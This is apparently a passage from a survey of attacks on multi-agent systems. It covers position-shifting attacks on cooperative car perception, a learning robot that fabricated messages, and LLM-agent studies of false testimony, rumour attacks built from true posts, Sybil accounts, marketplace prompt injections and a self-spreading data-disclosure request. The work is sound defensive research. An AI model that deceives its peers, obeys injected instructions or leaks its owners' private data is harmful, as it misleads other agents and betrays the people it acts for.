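A check that compares views has to tolerate small disagreements, because uncompromised cars produce them all the time. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, tested an attack that stays within this tolerance. The adversary shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by at most half a metre in each scan, without inventing or removing any vehicles.

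The map comparison ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. An invented car covers about 10 square metres of free road, which is well above that threshold. But if a car 4 metres long appears half a metre too far to one side, it covers only about 2 square metres, so the check ignores it. Checks that compare learned features have a similar problem, because the shift changes only about 50 of the 140,000 places in the grid and barely affects a measure of the whole grid.

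One wrong position does little harm, but a series of them can look like movement. The victim's software tracks the shifted vehicle, predicts that it is about to change lanes, and brakes. The adversary can also shift a vehicle the other way to hide its move into the victim's lane.

The researchers tested single scans and longer sequences on simulated and real recordings. In a recording, the victim can't respond to what it sees, so they also used the driving simulator CARLA, where a wrong decision changes what happens next. In CARLA, making a vehicle seem to approach caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios, and hiding a vehicle that really was approaching raised the risk of collision in 40%. Five existing defences, including the map comparison, each caught fewer than 13% of the attacks.

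Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a check that examines only the features around vehicles that matter for the next driving decision. It caught 58 to 84% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate may be too high for practical use, because if it applies to each scan, a car that scans ten times a second would average one false alarm every two seconds.

They also looked at attacks in the victim's blind spots. These attacks are hard to detect because other cars often can't see those places either. But the blind spots tend to be several lanes away, and in a typical example the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. An adversary that wants to cause an accident usually has to falsify something nearby, where the victim has its own view. The small shifts avoid this problem because the victim sees a vehicle about where it expects one.

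### Testing random groups of partners

A car can look for dishonest partners instead of false objects. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for this called ROBOSAC. The car first detects objects with only its own sensors. It then picks a few partners at random, adds their data and detects objects again. If the two results are similar, it accepts the group. Otherwise it picks another group at random, and if it runs out of time it uses only its own sensors.

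If a share η of the partners are attackers and the car wants *s* partners, a random group is honest with probability of about (1 − η)ˢ. The chance of finding at least one honest group in *N* draws is therefore

*p* = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ.

If 20% of agents are dishonest (η = 0.2) and each group has three agents (*s* = 3), a randomly drawn group is entirely honest with probability 0.512. Seven draws are enough for the probability *p* of getting at least one honest group to exceed 99%.

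For small teams, the formula overestimates the chance of drawing a group with no attacker, because it assumes that each partner in the group is picked independently. With one attacker among five partners, only four of the ten possible groups of three are honest, so the true probability is 0.4. The error matters most when the car has to find every honest partner. For a group of four, the formula gives nine draws, but only one of the five possible groups is honest, and nine draws find it 87% of the time. In the experiments, the method succeeded within nine draws in 89% of cases.

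Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on simulated LiDAR data. The next table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a car misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. The attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible.

| What the car uses | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Five honest partners | 81.3 |
| Three honest partners | 78.0 |
| ROBOSAC, up to 7 draws | 77.3 |
| ROBOSAC, up to 3 draws | 74.8 |
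| ROBOSAC, 1 draw | 69.8 |
| Its own sensors only | 63.5 |
| Partners including one attacker, no defence | 39.7 |

Without a defence, the car did much worse with its partners' data than with none. ROBOSAC recovered nearly all the benefit of having three honest partners, but each draw took 27 milliseconds on a fast graphics card. The simulated data had five scans a second, which leaves time for about seven draws between scans, or about three at ten scans a second.

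A car that keeps the same partners can stop testing once it has found an honest group. If its partners keep changing, it has to repeat the test at every scan.

Several groups have since worked on versions that need less computation or are more adaptable. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists CP-Guard, CP-Guard+ and CP-UniGuard, and a method that learns how consistently pairs of cars see the same scene and gives less weight to suspicious partners. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a new method, PRBI, with ROBOSAC and with PASAC, which is the sampling method in CP-Guard. The figures are the average number of tests per scan.

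| Attackers among five cars | ROBOSAC | PASAC | PRBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 | 4.79 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 10.36 | 6.60 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 8.29 | 7.59 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 4.73 | 8.00 | 2.86 |

The ROBOSAC figures match those Li and colleagues reported for its hardest setting, in which the car looks for every honest partner. With one attacker and a target of three partners, ROBOSAC needed only 2.31 draws on average, so the gap is smaller for a car that needs fewer partners.

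PRBI needs fewer tests because it reuses earlier results. At each scan it splits the cars into two groups and compares each group's result with the last result it accepted. Results from successive scans had a similarity of about 0.8 without an attack, but rarely more than 0.3 under attack. A random group has about a 1/2ᵏ chance of containing none of *k* attackers, so if a quarter of the tests come out clean, there are probably two attackers. The suspects are the cars that never appear in a clean group. Because the reference is an earlier result, the method can also work when someone has interfered with the victim's own sensors, though it assumes that the first scan was correct.

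With five cars, PRBI identified every attacker within about four scans on average. It wrongly flagged honest cars in only one setting, where it flagged 6% of them. It recovered 79 to 87% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. However, it needed about 100 scans with 15 cars and up to 500 with 20. At five scans a second, 500 scans take 100 seconds, and by then many of the cars may have driven apart.

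These results also come from simulated data and from attacks that cause large errors. Li and colleagues warned that a subtler attack might get past ROBOSAC, though they knew of none in 2023. The small shifts are such an attack, and ROBOSAC was one of the five defences that mostly missed them. They would probably get past PRBI too, since a vehicle that moves half a metre between scans still looks much like it did before.

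### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

Robots that learn to work together can also learn what messages to send each other. These learned messages are lists of numbers that nobody designed, so a receiver can't easily compare them with a map of free and occupied space.

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes tests with teams of simulated robots trained on a grid. In two tasks, six robots earned rewards for visiting squares that no robot had visited. In a third, 16 robots had to reach their assigned squares without blocking one another. The researchers then replaced one robot with a selfish one that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the others kept their trained behaviour. The table shows the average reward of the cooperative robots.

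| Task | All cooperative | Selfish robot can't send messages | Selfish robot sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the whole map | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Visit one side of the map | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reach assigned squares | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The selfish robot learned to send false messages without being instructed to deceive. The researchers decoded the messages and found that the cooperative robots had truthfully reported which squares they had visited, while the selfish robot had not. Its reward was more than twice as high as when it couldn't send messages. In all three tasks, the cooperative robots did worse than a team trained without communication.

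Silence did much less harm than false messages. When the selfish robot couldn't send messages, the team lost between 5% and 40% as much as when the robot could, depending on the task. This is only a rough comparison of filtering with fabrication, because a robot that chose which true messages to send might do more harm than a silent one.

The selfish robot had a reason to lie only because it was competing with the team for the same squares. In a version where they had separate areas, its messages made no difference to anyone's reward. The cooperative robots recovered most of their losses when they trained further with the selfish robot present. However, Blumenkamp and Prorok left joint training of both sides for future work, so the recovery doesn't show how the team would do against a robot that keeps adapting.

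### Voting over subsets of messages

In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) propose a defence called the ablated message ensemble, which doesn't require the receiver to understand the messages. During training, each agent learns to act on its own observations and *k* messages picked at random. Once deployed, it works out what it would do for every subset of *k* messages. It then takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a number such as a speed.

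Suppose an agent receives nine messages and computes a speed from each of the 36 possible pairs (*k* = 2). If two messages are corrupted, the other seven form 21 honest pairs. If these all give speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the median is also in that range, even if the other 15 pairs all give 100, because more than half of the pairs are honest. With three corrupted messages, only 15 pairs are honest, so the median is no longer guaranteed to stay within the honest pairs' range.

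In general, if an agent receives *M* messages and *C* of them are corrupted, the median is safe in this sense when

C(*M* − *C*, *k*) > ½ C(*M*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Fewer than half of the messages may be corrupted in any case, and for larger subsets the limit is stricter:

| Messages per subset (*k*), nine received | Subsets | Corrupted messages allowed |
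|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 |

When the agent chooses between separate actions by vote, the winning action must have more votes than there are subsets with a corrupted message. In the example with two corrupted messages, that means at least 16 of the 36 votes. At least one of those votes must then come from a pair with no corrupted message. The agent can check this condition at every step without knowing which messages are corrupted, but it has to assume a maximum number of corrupted messages.

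Sun and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks, collecting food and managing stock, with nine and ten agents. They set *k* to 2 and also trained attackers to do as much harm as possible. With one or two corrupted messages, the agent did about as well as without an attack. With three, it still did better than agents without the defence, which sometimes did worse than agents that couldn't communicate. The method can require many calculations when there are many agents. The agent can reduce them by using a random sample of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

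The certificate guarantees an action that some honest messages support, which may not be the right action. Suppose all nine messages are honest, but only one sender can see an obstacle. Its warning is in eight of the 36 pairs, so even if all eight vote to brake, the agent drives on by 28 votes to 8. The certificate still holds, because honest pairs voted to drive on.

Larger subsets would give the warning more influence. Each message is in *k*/9 of the subsets, so a single message can win the vote if *k* is at least 5. But a single false message is then also in most of the subsets, so the method no longer guarantees protection against even one.

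## Experiments on language-model agents given false or selected evidence

Agents built on language models exchange ordinary sentences, rather than the lists of numbers exchanged by the robots with learned messages. An agent can use a sentence to report an obstacle, but also to tell the receiver what to do.

A language model reads a text and writes a continuation. A program turns the model into an agent by assembling a single text for it at each step, containing the owner's instructions, the task, messages from other agents and any search results. The model's reply may include a command, such as one to make a payment, which the program carries out, or a message to another agent, whose program copies it into the text its own model reads.

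A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. A false entry in a car's list of objects can make the car brake but can't make it stop checking its sensors, whereas a sentence in a message can have that kind of effect on a language model. In a prompt injection, a supplier places an instruction where the receiver expects information, and the model may follow it as if its owner had written it. The instruction itself is neither true nor false, but the supplier usually misrepresents its source by presenting it as coming from someone with authority over the agent.

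Many early experiments used debates, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues showed that adversarial agents can steer a debate toward a wrong answer chosen in advance, and Lee and Tiwari showed that a prompt can copy itself from agent to agent. *When Truth Is Distributed* points out that such studies mainly measured how the attack changed the final output, and didn't track which agents believed a false claim and which passed it on.

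### Five witnesses and a turnip

*When Truth Is Distributed* gives each agent different information, so the agents have to rely on one another. It uses 120 short stories, each with five characters and an object that they move three to five times. The question is where the object ends up. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the green pantry. A language model plays each character and at first knows only what that character saw:

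| Agent | What the agent saw |
|---|---|
| Amelia | The first move |
| Ella | The starting place and the first move |
| Mason | The starting place and the second move |
| Hannah | The second and third moves |
| Lucas | The third move |

Lucas saw the last move but can't know it was the last. Amelia, Mason and Lucas can work out the answer together. Each story has five agents, one of whom may later deceive. The other four have enough evidence between them, but none has enough alone.

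The agents first answer privately. They then receive each other's testimony, answer again, and hold three rounds of public discussion with a private answer after each. They may answer "unknown". The researchers tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, using one model at a time for all five agents, and ran each story in an honest and a deceptive version. In the deceptive version, one of the two agents who saw the last move gives false testimony and defends it throughout the discussion. The researchers used three forms of deception, in 40 stories each:

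- The deceiver invents an extra move. In the turnip story, Hannah claims that the turnip later went back to the green bottle.
- The deceiver adds no move but claims to have seen the object in its earlier place after the last move.
- The deceiver passes on a true private report of the object's earlier place, but claims to have received it after the last move.

The outdated report resembles filtering because its content is true, but its false date makes it a fabrication of the report's provenance.

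The next table shows the final answers of the four other agents in 360 honest and 360 deceptive runs. A majority means at least three of the four.

| Final result | Honest runs | Deceptive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.50% | 42.22% |
| Majority for some other location | 0.56% | 0.28% |

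The fall in correct majorities exaggerates how badly the agents reasoned. In the deceptive runs, the testimony by design fits exactly two timelines, one if the deceiver is unreliable and one if the other witness to the last move is. The agents know that at most one of them may be unreliable, but not which one. They are told to answer "unknown" when the evidence allows two endings, so many of the runs without a consensus may reflect sound reasoning. The increase in wrong majorities, from 4.44% to 43.33%, is a better measure of the harm.

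The deceptive runs produced three times as many wrong majorities as correct ones (156 against 51), whereas guessing between the two timelines would have produced about as many of each. One reason may be that a false claim about a later event need not contradict anyone. For example, Lucas saw the turnip go into the pantry but not what happened next, so an agent who believes every witness concludes that it is in the green bottle. Consistent with this, invented moves did the most harm and outdated reports the least. In every story, one or two honest agents had also last seen the object at the false location, so their true but old evidence seemed to support the deceiver.

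The three agents who hadn't seen the last move mentioned both witnesses about equally often, but by the final round 70.7% of their statements supported the deceiver and only 25.4% supported the honest witness. Of the agents who had relied only on the true testimony in the first round, 83% had also taken up the false testimony by the second, whereas only 38% of those who had relied on the false testimony took up the true one. Even among agents whose statements drew on both testimonies, fewer than 45% voted for the truth.

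Most of the damage occurred as soon as the agents read the testimony. Before that, they voted "unknown" more than three-quarters of the time. By the first vote afterwards, the gap between honest and deceptive runs in how often the majority was correct had already reached about 85% of its final size. Discussion then strengthened whichever answer was ahead, raising the share of correct majorities by about 11 percentage points in the honest runs and the share of wrong majorities by about 16 points in the deceptive runs.

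Grok-4.5 did best in the honest runs and worst in the deceptive ones, so a model that combines honest evidence well can still be misled by false evidence. All three models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and they might do better with more. The researchers also wrote the deceiver's false account and did not let the deceiver switch to another. The experiments therefore measured how a group responds to a particular lie, but not how often agents would choose to lie or how much harm a more flexible liar could do.

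### False claims that outlast their source

To separate the effect of false testimony from the effect of the deceiver taking part in the discussion, the researchers repeated the 120 stories with GPT-5.5 and removed the key witness before the discussion. The witness left behind true testimony, no testimony or false testimony. With no testimony, the other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 stories, about as many as with true testimony. With false testimony, they did so in 37, only slightly more than when the deceiver stayed.

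In the last round, after the deceiver had left, 273 of the honest agents' statements still cited the false testimony and 197 accepted its conclusion. When the deceiver stayed, more agents cited the testimony, but the final answers were much the same. Removing a dishonest agent after it has spoken may therefore achieve little unless someone also removes its claims.

Withholding evidence did almost no harm in this test, whereas lying reduced the group's correct majorities by about 60%. The researchers chose stories that the other four agents could solve without the silent agent's evidence, so the result doesn't show that withholding evidence is generally harmless.

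They also added three observers who had seen none of the events. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a correct majority in 32 runs, against 31 for the participants, and a wrong majority in 18, against 51. When the observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities in the whole group fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. The observers discussed both testimonies and rarely accepted either, so adding them made the group wrong less often but undecided more often. This is useful if a wrong decision is worse than a delay.

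A false claim also spread through honest agents in a less controlled test. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, messaging and trading for weeks. The testers induced one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting details, for example that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

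In this case, agents that were not working for the attacker relayed the original fabrication and added new ones. A receiver who traced the supporting comments would have found many different authors, which could make the claim look better supported than it was. But this was a single incident with no comparison run, and the testers' nudges make it hard to tell how far the claim would have spread without them.

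Microsoft Research also tested Sybil identities on the platform. One party ran three accounts with official-sounding names, which asked agents for information and vouched for each other. Many agents treated this as independent confirmation and complied. One agent named five contacts and summarised its private conversations with each. The agents that complied were trying to be careful, but they checked the request only with accounts the attacker controlled.

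### True posts that support a false rumour

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tried to mislead agents using only true statements. They define this kind of attack with two conditions. A piece of evidence *e* has "local truth" if it is fully consistent with what really happened, written as

P(*e* | *G*) = 1,

where *G* is the true state of the world. A set of evidence *E* meets the "global lie" condition if it leads the reader to consider a false explanation *F* more likely than the real explanation *R*:

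P(*F* | *E*) > P(*R* | *E*).

A set of evidence can meet the conditions for both local truth and a global lie, because every item can be true while the set as a whole leads a reader to a false conclusion. For example, a seller might remove the complaints from a page of genuine reviews.

For their tests, Hu and colleagues adapted PHEME, a collection of Twitter posts about real news events in which people had labelled the posts as true, false or unverified rumours, or as non-rumours. Their version covers six events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. It contains 4,950 posts labelled true or non-rumour, which the attackers can use as material, and 1,090 rumours that they can try to make readers believe.

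In each test, a group of attacking agents used the true material to produce a short series of posts that favoured a rumour, and fake accounts published them. Five other agents, acting as neutral analysts, each read the posts and drew their own conclusions before the researchers asked them whether the rumour was true. The attack succeeded with an agent if that agent said yes.

One rumour was that a police officer on patrol was the first victim at Charlie Hebdo, although the attackers had killed people inside the building before they killed him. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the posts describe the officer patrolling near the building and confronting the attackers, but none of them says that he died first. The reader concludes that he did, with a stated confidence of 92%.

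The attack succeeded in an average of 74.4% of cases with the eight proprietary models and 70.6% with the six open-weight models. The paper refers to 14 model families, but it lists 14 models from four families. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Readers who accepted the rumour |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% |
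| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 76.8% |

The two DeepSeek models in the table are designed to reason step by step before answering, and the attack misled them more often than the Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Hu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable because the model tries to connect the posts into a story. They also explicitly told two models to reason step by step when reading about Charlie Hebdo. The attack's success rate rose from 67.8% to 70.9% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model in the table and from 77.0% to 81.7% for the 7-billion DeepSeek model.

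These increases are small. The paper's main results give 74.9%, not 77.0%, for the same DeepSeek model and event, so the figures seem to vary by a couple of points even when the instructions don't change. The proprietary models show the opposite trend, as the more capable GPT-4.1 models and the newer Claude models were misled less often. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some small open-weight reasoning models were more vulnerable than comparable models, but not the claim that better reasoning generally makes agents easier to mislead.

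The researchers also tested whether two later checks would catch the errors. The first was a vote, which accepted a rumour if at least three of the five readers had accepted it. In the second, an AI judge decided after seeing the posts and the readers' reports. Hu and colleagues report that more than 60% of the rumours got past these checks, with the AI judge doing slightly better than the vote.

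Neither check was very independent. The readers who voted had all seen the same posts, so they could easily share an error. The judge was the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it served as a reader. The test shows that errors can pass through a weak second stage, but a judge that could look up other sources might catch many more.

### Whether selection did the work

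The claim that these agents were misled by truths alone depends partly on an attacking agent's judgment of what was true. People had labelled the original Twitter posts, but the readers saw new posts that the attacking agents had written. One attacking agent compared these with the originals and was supposed to reject anything false. Hu and colleagues report no independent check by people or another system. They describe the rule as rejecting changes that are "too fake", which suggests that smaller changes may have passed.

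Some of the paper's own examples cast doubt on the check. One rumour was that 13 hostages were being held in a café in Sydney. The attackers' material for it includes the phrase "13 individuals counted", and a later summary describes the number as confirmed. Another rumour was that the Germanwings plane disappeared from radar at 9:39, and the material for it includes a 9:39 time stamp. If the paper is right that these claims are false, these statements come close to asserting the falsehood directly. The readers may then have believed a fabrication rather than drawn a wrong conclusion from true facts.

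It is also unclear whether all the rumours were false. According to the main text, the attackers' targets included unverified rumours as well as false ones, but the appendix mentions only false ones. A reader who accepts an unverified rumour may be too confident but is not necessarily wrong.

The paper also reports no baseline test in which agents answered the same question after reading neutral posts or true posts picked at random. Some agents might have accepted a plausible rumour anyway, so the result doesn't show how much of the 74.4% was due to the attack.

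Hu and colleagues removed parts of their system in tests on posts about Charlie Hebdo, which is the closest substitute for a comparison with a neutral feed. The full attack worked in 77.0% of cases. It worked in 69.7% without the step that orders the posts, in 63.5% without the step in which one agent criticises the others' drafts, and in 26.8% with a single attacking agent in place of the team. That agent was also trying to mislead the readers, so a neutral feed would probably have misled them no more often. The full attack therefore seems to have had a real effect, at least for that event.

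In the same tests, the single agent and the team both had access to true material, but the team succeeded nearly three times as often, which suggests that access alone wasn't enough to make the attack work. Because the attackers wrote new posts, they could change the emphasis and wording as well as choose which facts to include. A supplier that can only hide some of the original messages has less freedom. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers would have to show readers a chosen subset of the original posts, unaltered.

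The number of rumours behind each result is uncertain too. For the event with the least material, a week of speculation about Vladimir Putin's whereabouts, most of the success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth. Six rumours with five readers each would produce that pattern, although the data set lists 126 rumours for the event. If only six were used, a single rumour could change the event's success rate by 17 percentage points.

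The readers overlook how the posts were selected, like a buyer who sees three passed tests without asking how many the seller ran. But an agent asked to summarise posts has no particular reason to assume that an opponent chose them. Instructions that mention this possibility might improve performance, though they might also make the agents distrust honest posts. The attack was less effective when the series of posts was long. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because longer series contain more contradictions, which would be consistent with the proofs in which an adversary does more harm if it can remove conflicting evidence.

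### False claims and hidden instructions in a market

The witnesses in the turnip story belong to one group, but agents also deal with outsiders that want something from them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants certain items and amenities at the lowest price. The assistant searches for businesses and reads their descriptions, and can then ask questions, receive offers and pay.

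The experiment tested how misleading text in a business's description affected an assistant's choice of business. Some descriptions contained false credentials, invented customer praise or false warnings about competitors. Others contained prompt injections, which told the assistant to choose that business. The stronger injection also claimed there was an emergency and accused the competitors of serious wrongdoing. An honest description served as the baseline, and the outcome was the average number of payments each business received, out of a maximum of three.

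| Model | False credentials and praise | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often took all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Raised payments to the dishonest business | Often took all the payments |
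| Qwen3-4B | Raised payments to the dishonest business | Often took all the payments |

Another model, Qwen3-14B, often failed to complete a purchase and made few payments to any business, so its low figures don't show that it resisted the manipulation.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post gives a slightly different account. It names Claude Sonnet 4, not 4.5, as the model that resisted every attack, and a caption describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In both accounts, some models resisted nearly every attack while others followed hidden instructions completely.

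The injections affected the vulnerable models more than the false credentials did. An assistant that sees a false award still has to weigh it against price and menu, whereas one that obeys an instruction to choose the restaurant makes no comparison. However, the stronger injection combined an instruction with false claims about the competitors, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

The assistants also did little to compare businesses. In tests of whether the order of offers mattered, all the models chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time. Most contacted only a few businesses even when the search returned many. Giving them 100 search results instead of three made customers worse off, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The protections described in game theory and robust aggregation rely on the receiver comparing suppliers. An agent that takes the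 first acceptable offer loses them, and a dishonest supplier can reach it first just by answering quickly.

Instructions can also spread between agents. In one Microsoft Research test, an agent received a single message with a request to disclose private data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all complied. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and caused over 100 calls to language models, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for. The message included an instruction to repeat it, whereas a false report can spread only if agents believe it and choose to repeat it.

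### Strange arguments over coffee beans

Newer models may recognise false awards and crude injections because these resemble attacks from their training. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested stranger claims in a smaller version of the market. One seller has ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each, and one buyer values them at $8 each. Any price between $4 and $8 benefits both, and a sale below $4 counts as a loss for the seller.

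Many of the roughly 30,000 bargaining strategies generated for the buyer depended on absurd fabrications, such as an international treaty that limits the price of coffee beans, or a payment program that mathematically cannot pay more than a few dollars. A person would probably dismiss such claims at once.

| Seller | Games in which the seller took a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
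| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

Without these strategies, GPT-5.1 played itself 1,000 times and neither side took a loss. A true loss rate of up to about 0.3% could produce this result, so the 0.5% probably reflects a real but small effect. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline for the other two sellers. Qwen3-4B might sometimes sell too cheaply even to an ordinary buyer, so the strategies may have caused only part of the 17.1%.

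The averages also understate the risk from a persistent attacker, because a buyer who finds a strategy that works would reuse it rather than keep choosing at random from 30,000. The success rate of the best strategies would show this risk, but Huang and colleagues report only the average over all strategies. They mention that a companion study found a similar pattern with newer models, including GPT-5.4, but give no figures for it.

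They suggest that the strange claims work because developers train and test models against tricks that fool people. The models did recognise familiar tactics, such as appeals to authority, and held their price. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Researchers could test it by training a model on some of the strange strategies and then trying unrelated ones on it.

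### Why these rates don't rank fabrication and filtering

Comparing the 43.33% of wrong majorities after false testimony with the 74.4% success rate of supposedly true posts does not show that filtering is the stronger attack, because the experiments differ in too many ways.

| | *When Truth Is Distributed* | Hu and colleagues | *Magentic Marketplace* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | Fixed false testimony | New posts based on true ones | False claims and hidden instructions |
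| Who supplies it | One of five agents | Several fake accounts | A competing business |
| What counts as harm | At least three of four agents choose the false location | One reader accepts the rumour | Payments go to the dishonest business |
| Comparison without an attack | Yes | No | Yes |

The difference in outcome measures could by itself produce a large gap. A wrong majority requires three agents to make the same mistake, while each misled reader counts as a success for the posts. The share of individual votes for the deceiver's location would be more comparable to the share of readers misled. That share of votes rose by 38 to 44 percentage points over honest runs, depending on the model, but the results for the posts include no honest runs for comparison.

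The attackers also had different opportunities. The deceptive witness faced another eyewitness and three agents with partial knowledge, and everyone knew that one participant might be unreliable. Hu and colleagues don't report the corruption fraction, which here is the share of posts in a reader's feed that came from the attackers. Their attackers could also revise posts until one of their own agents judged them convincing, while the deceptive witness had to follow its script. The two experiments also used different models, and those in the deception study were generally newer.

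Even a perfectly matched pair of rates might not separate the effects of fabrication and filtering. If some of the rewritten posts were false, their success rate reflects both. The outdated reports in the deception study also mix the two, because they combine true content with a false date.

A direct comparison would give the same receivers the same questions and vary only what a supplier may do to the evidence. The object stories suit this comparison because the researchers know whether each statement is true. Suppose a messenger collects the reports in the turnip story and passes them to a new agent that has seen nothing. The messenger can make the green bottle look like the last location by inventing one report that the turnip was moved back there. It can also remove the third move from what Hannah and Lucas reported. In that case, the new agent sees only true statements, which trace the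 turnip from the pantry to the blue box and then to the bottle.

The experiment would need at least five versions of each story:

1. The receiver sees all the true reports.
2. A random selection of true reports is missing.
3. The messenger has chosen which true reports to hide, without changing the rest.
4. The messenger has added false reports to the full set.
5. The messenger has reworded the reports that remain in version 3, keeping them true.

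Random omissions show how much harm comes from having less evidence, so the difference between versions 2 and 3 measures the effect of choosing what to hide. The difference between versions 3 and 5 measures the added effect of wording. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that every supposedly true statement is true. The researchers would also have to give the messenger the same number of changes and the same chance to improve its attack in each version. They would have to record "unknown" separately from wrong answers.

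Experiments should also vary whether the receiver knows how many reports to expect. If it knows that Lucas was present and receives nothing from him, it has a reason to answer "unknown". A false report doesn't give it that reason, because no report is missing.

Each version would need nearly 400 independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 40% and 50%. The deception study had 360 runs of each kind, but these came from 120 stories, so they weren't fully independent. Using the same stories in every version would reduce the number of runs needed, because some stories are harder than others whatever the supplier does.

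## Tests of defences for language-model agents

A server can take the median of five temperatures but not of five sentences. A program can turn sentences into lists of numbers and compare those, but sentences that differ by one word can have opposite meanings, such as "the payment went through" and "the payment never went through". Defences for language-model agents therefore need a substitute for the distance between reports. Researchers have mainly tried counting how many agents give the same answer, asking each agent how confident it is, and having the receiver judge every answer itself. In this section, the corruption fraction is a share of agents.

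### Votes among similar models

A vote works best when the voters make independent mistakes. Agents that run the same model, or models trained on much the same text, often don't. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of effective votes,

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6, and no number of voters is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of language models held only about 2.2 effective votes, and that no way of weighting them could extract a third.

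*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Better models don't remove the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that were individually more accurate, as well as between models from the same developer.

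Voting can still help when a question has many possible answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that agents that are wrong may then give different answers, while those that are right give the same one. If three of seven agents correctly answer 42 and the others answer 17, 38, 40 and 56, then 42 wins although most agents are wrong. But liars can agree on a wrong answer beforehand. If three of those four were liars who all answered 56, they would tie with the correct agents. If many honest agents already make the same mistake, a liar only has to vote with them.

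One remedy is to count votes by model family instead of by agent. If five agents run one model and two others each run a different one, the five win every ordinary vote on which they agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, describes voting first within each family and then between families. Its analysis favours this method when the families differ in size, errors are more correlated within families than between them, and no family is usually wrong. The method also requires knowing which model each agent runs, which a dishonest agent could misreport.

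A bad agent can do harm even if the group doesn't adopt its proposal. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups with a controlled share of Byzantine agents had to agree on a value that an honest agent had initially proposed. They failed mostly by not reaching a decision rather than by choosing an invalid value.

### Following the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language-model agents coped with six malicious members. In the Byzantine generals problem, a group of seven can tolerate at most two.

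In their confidence-weighted voting method, each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. Finally, the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 can therefore overrule six with 0.8.

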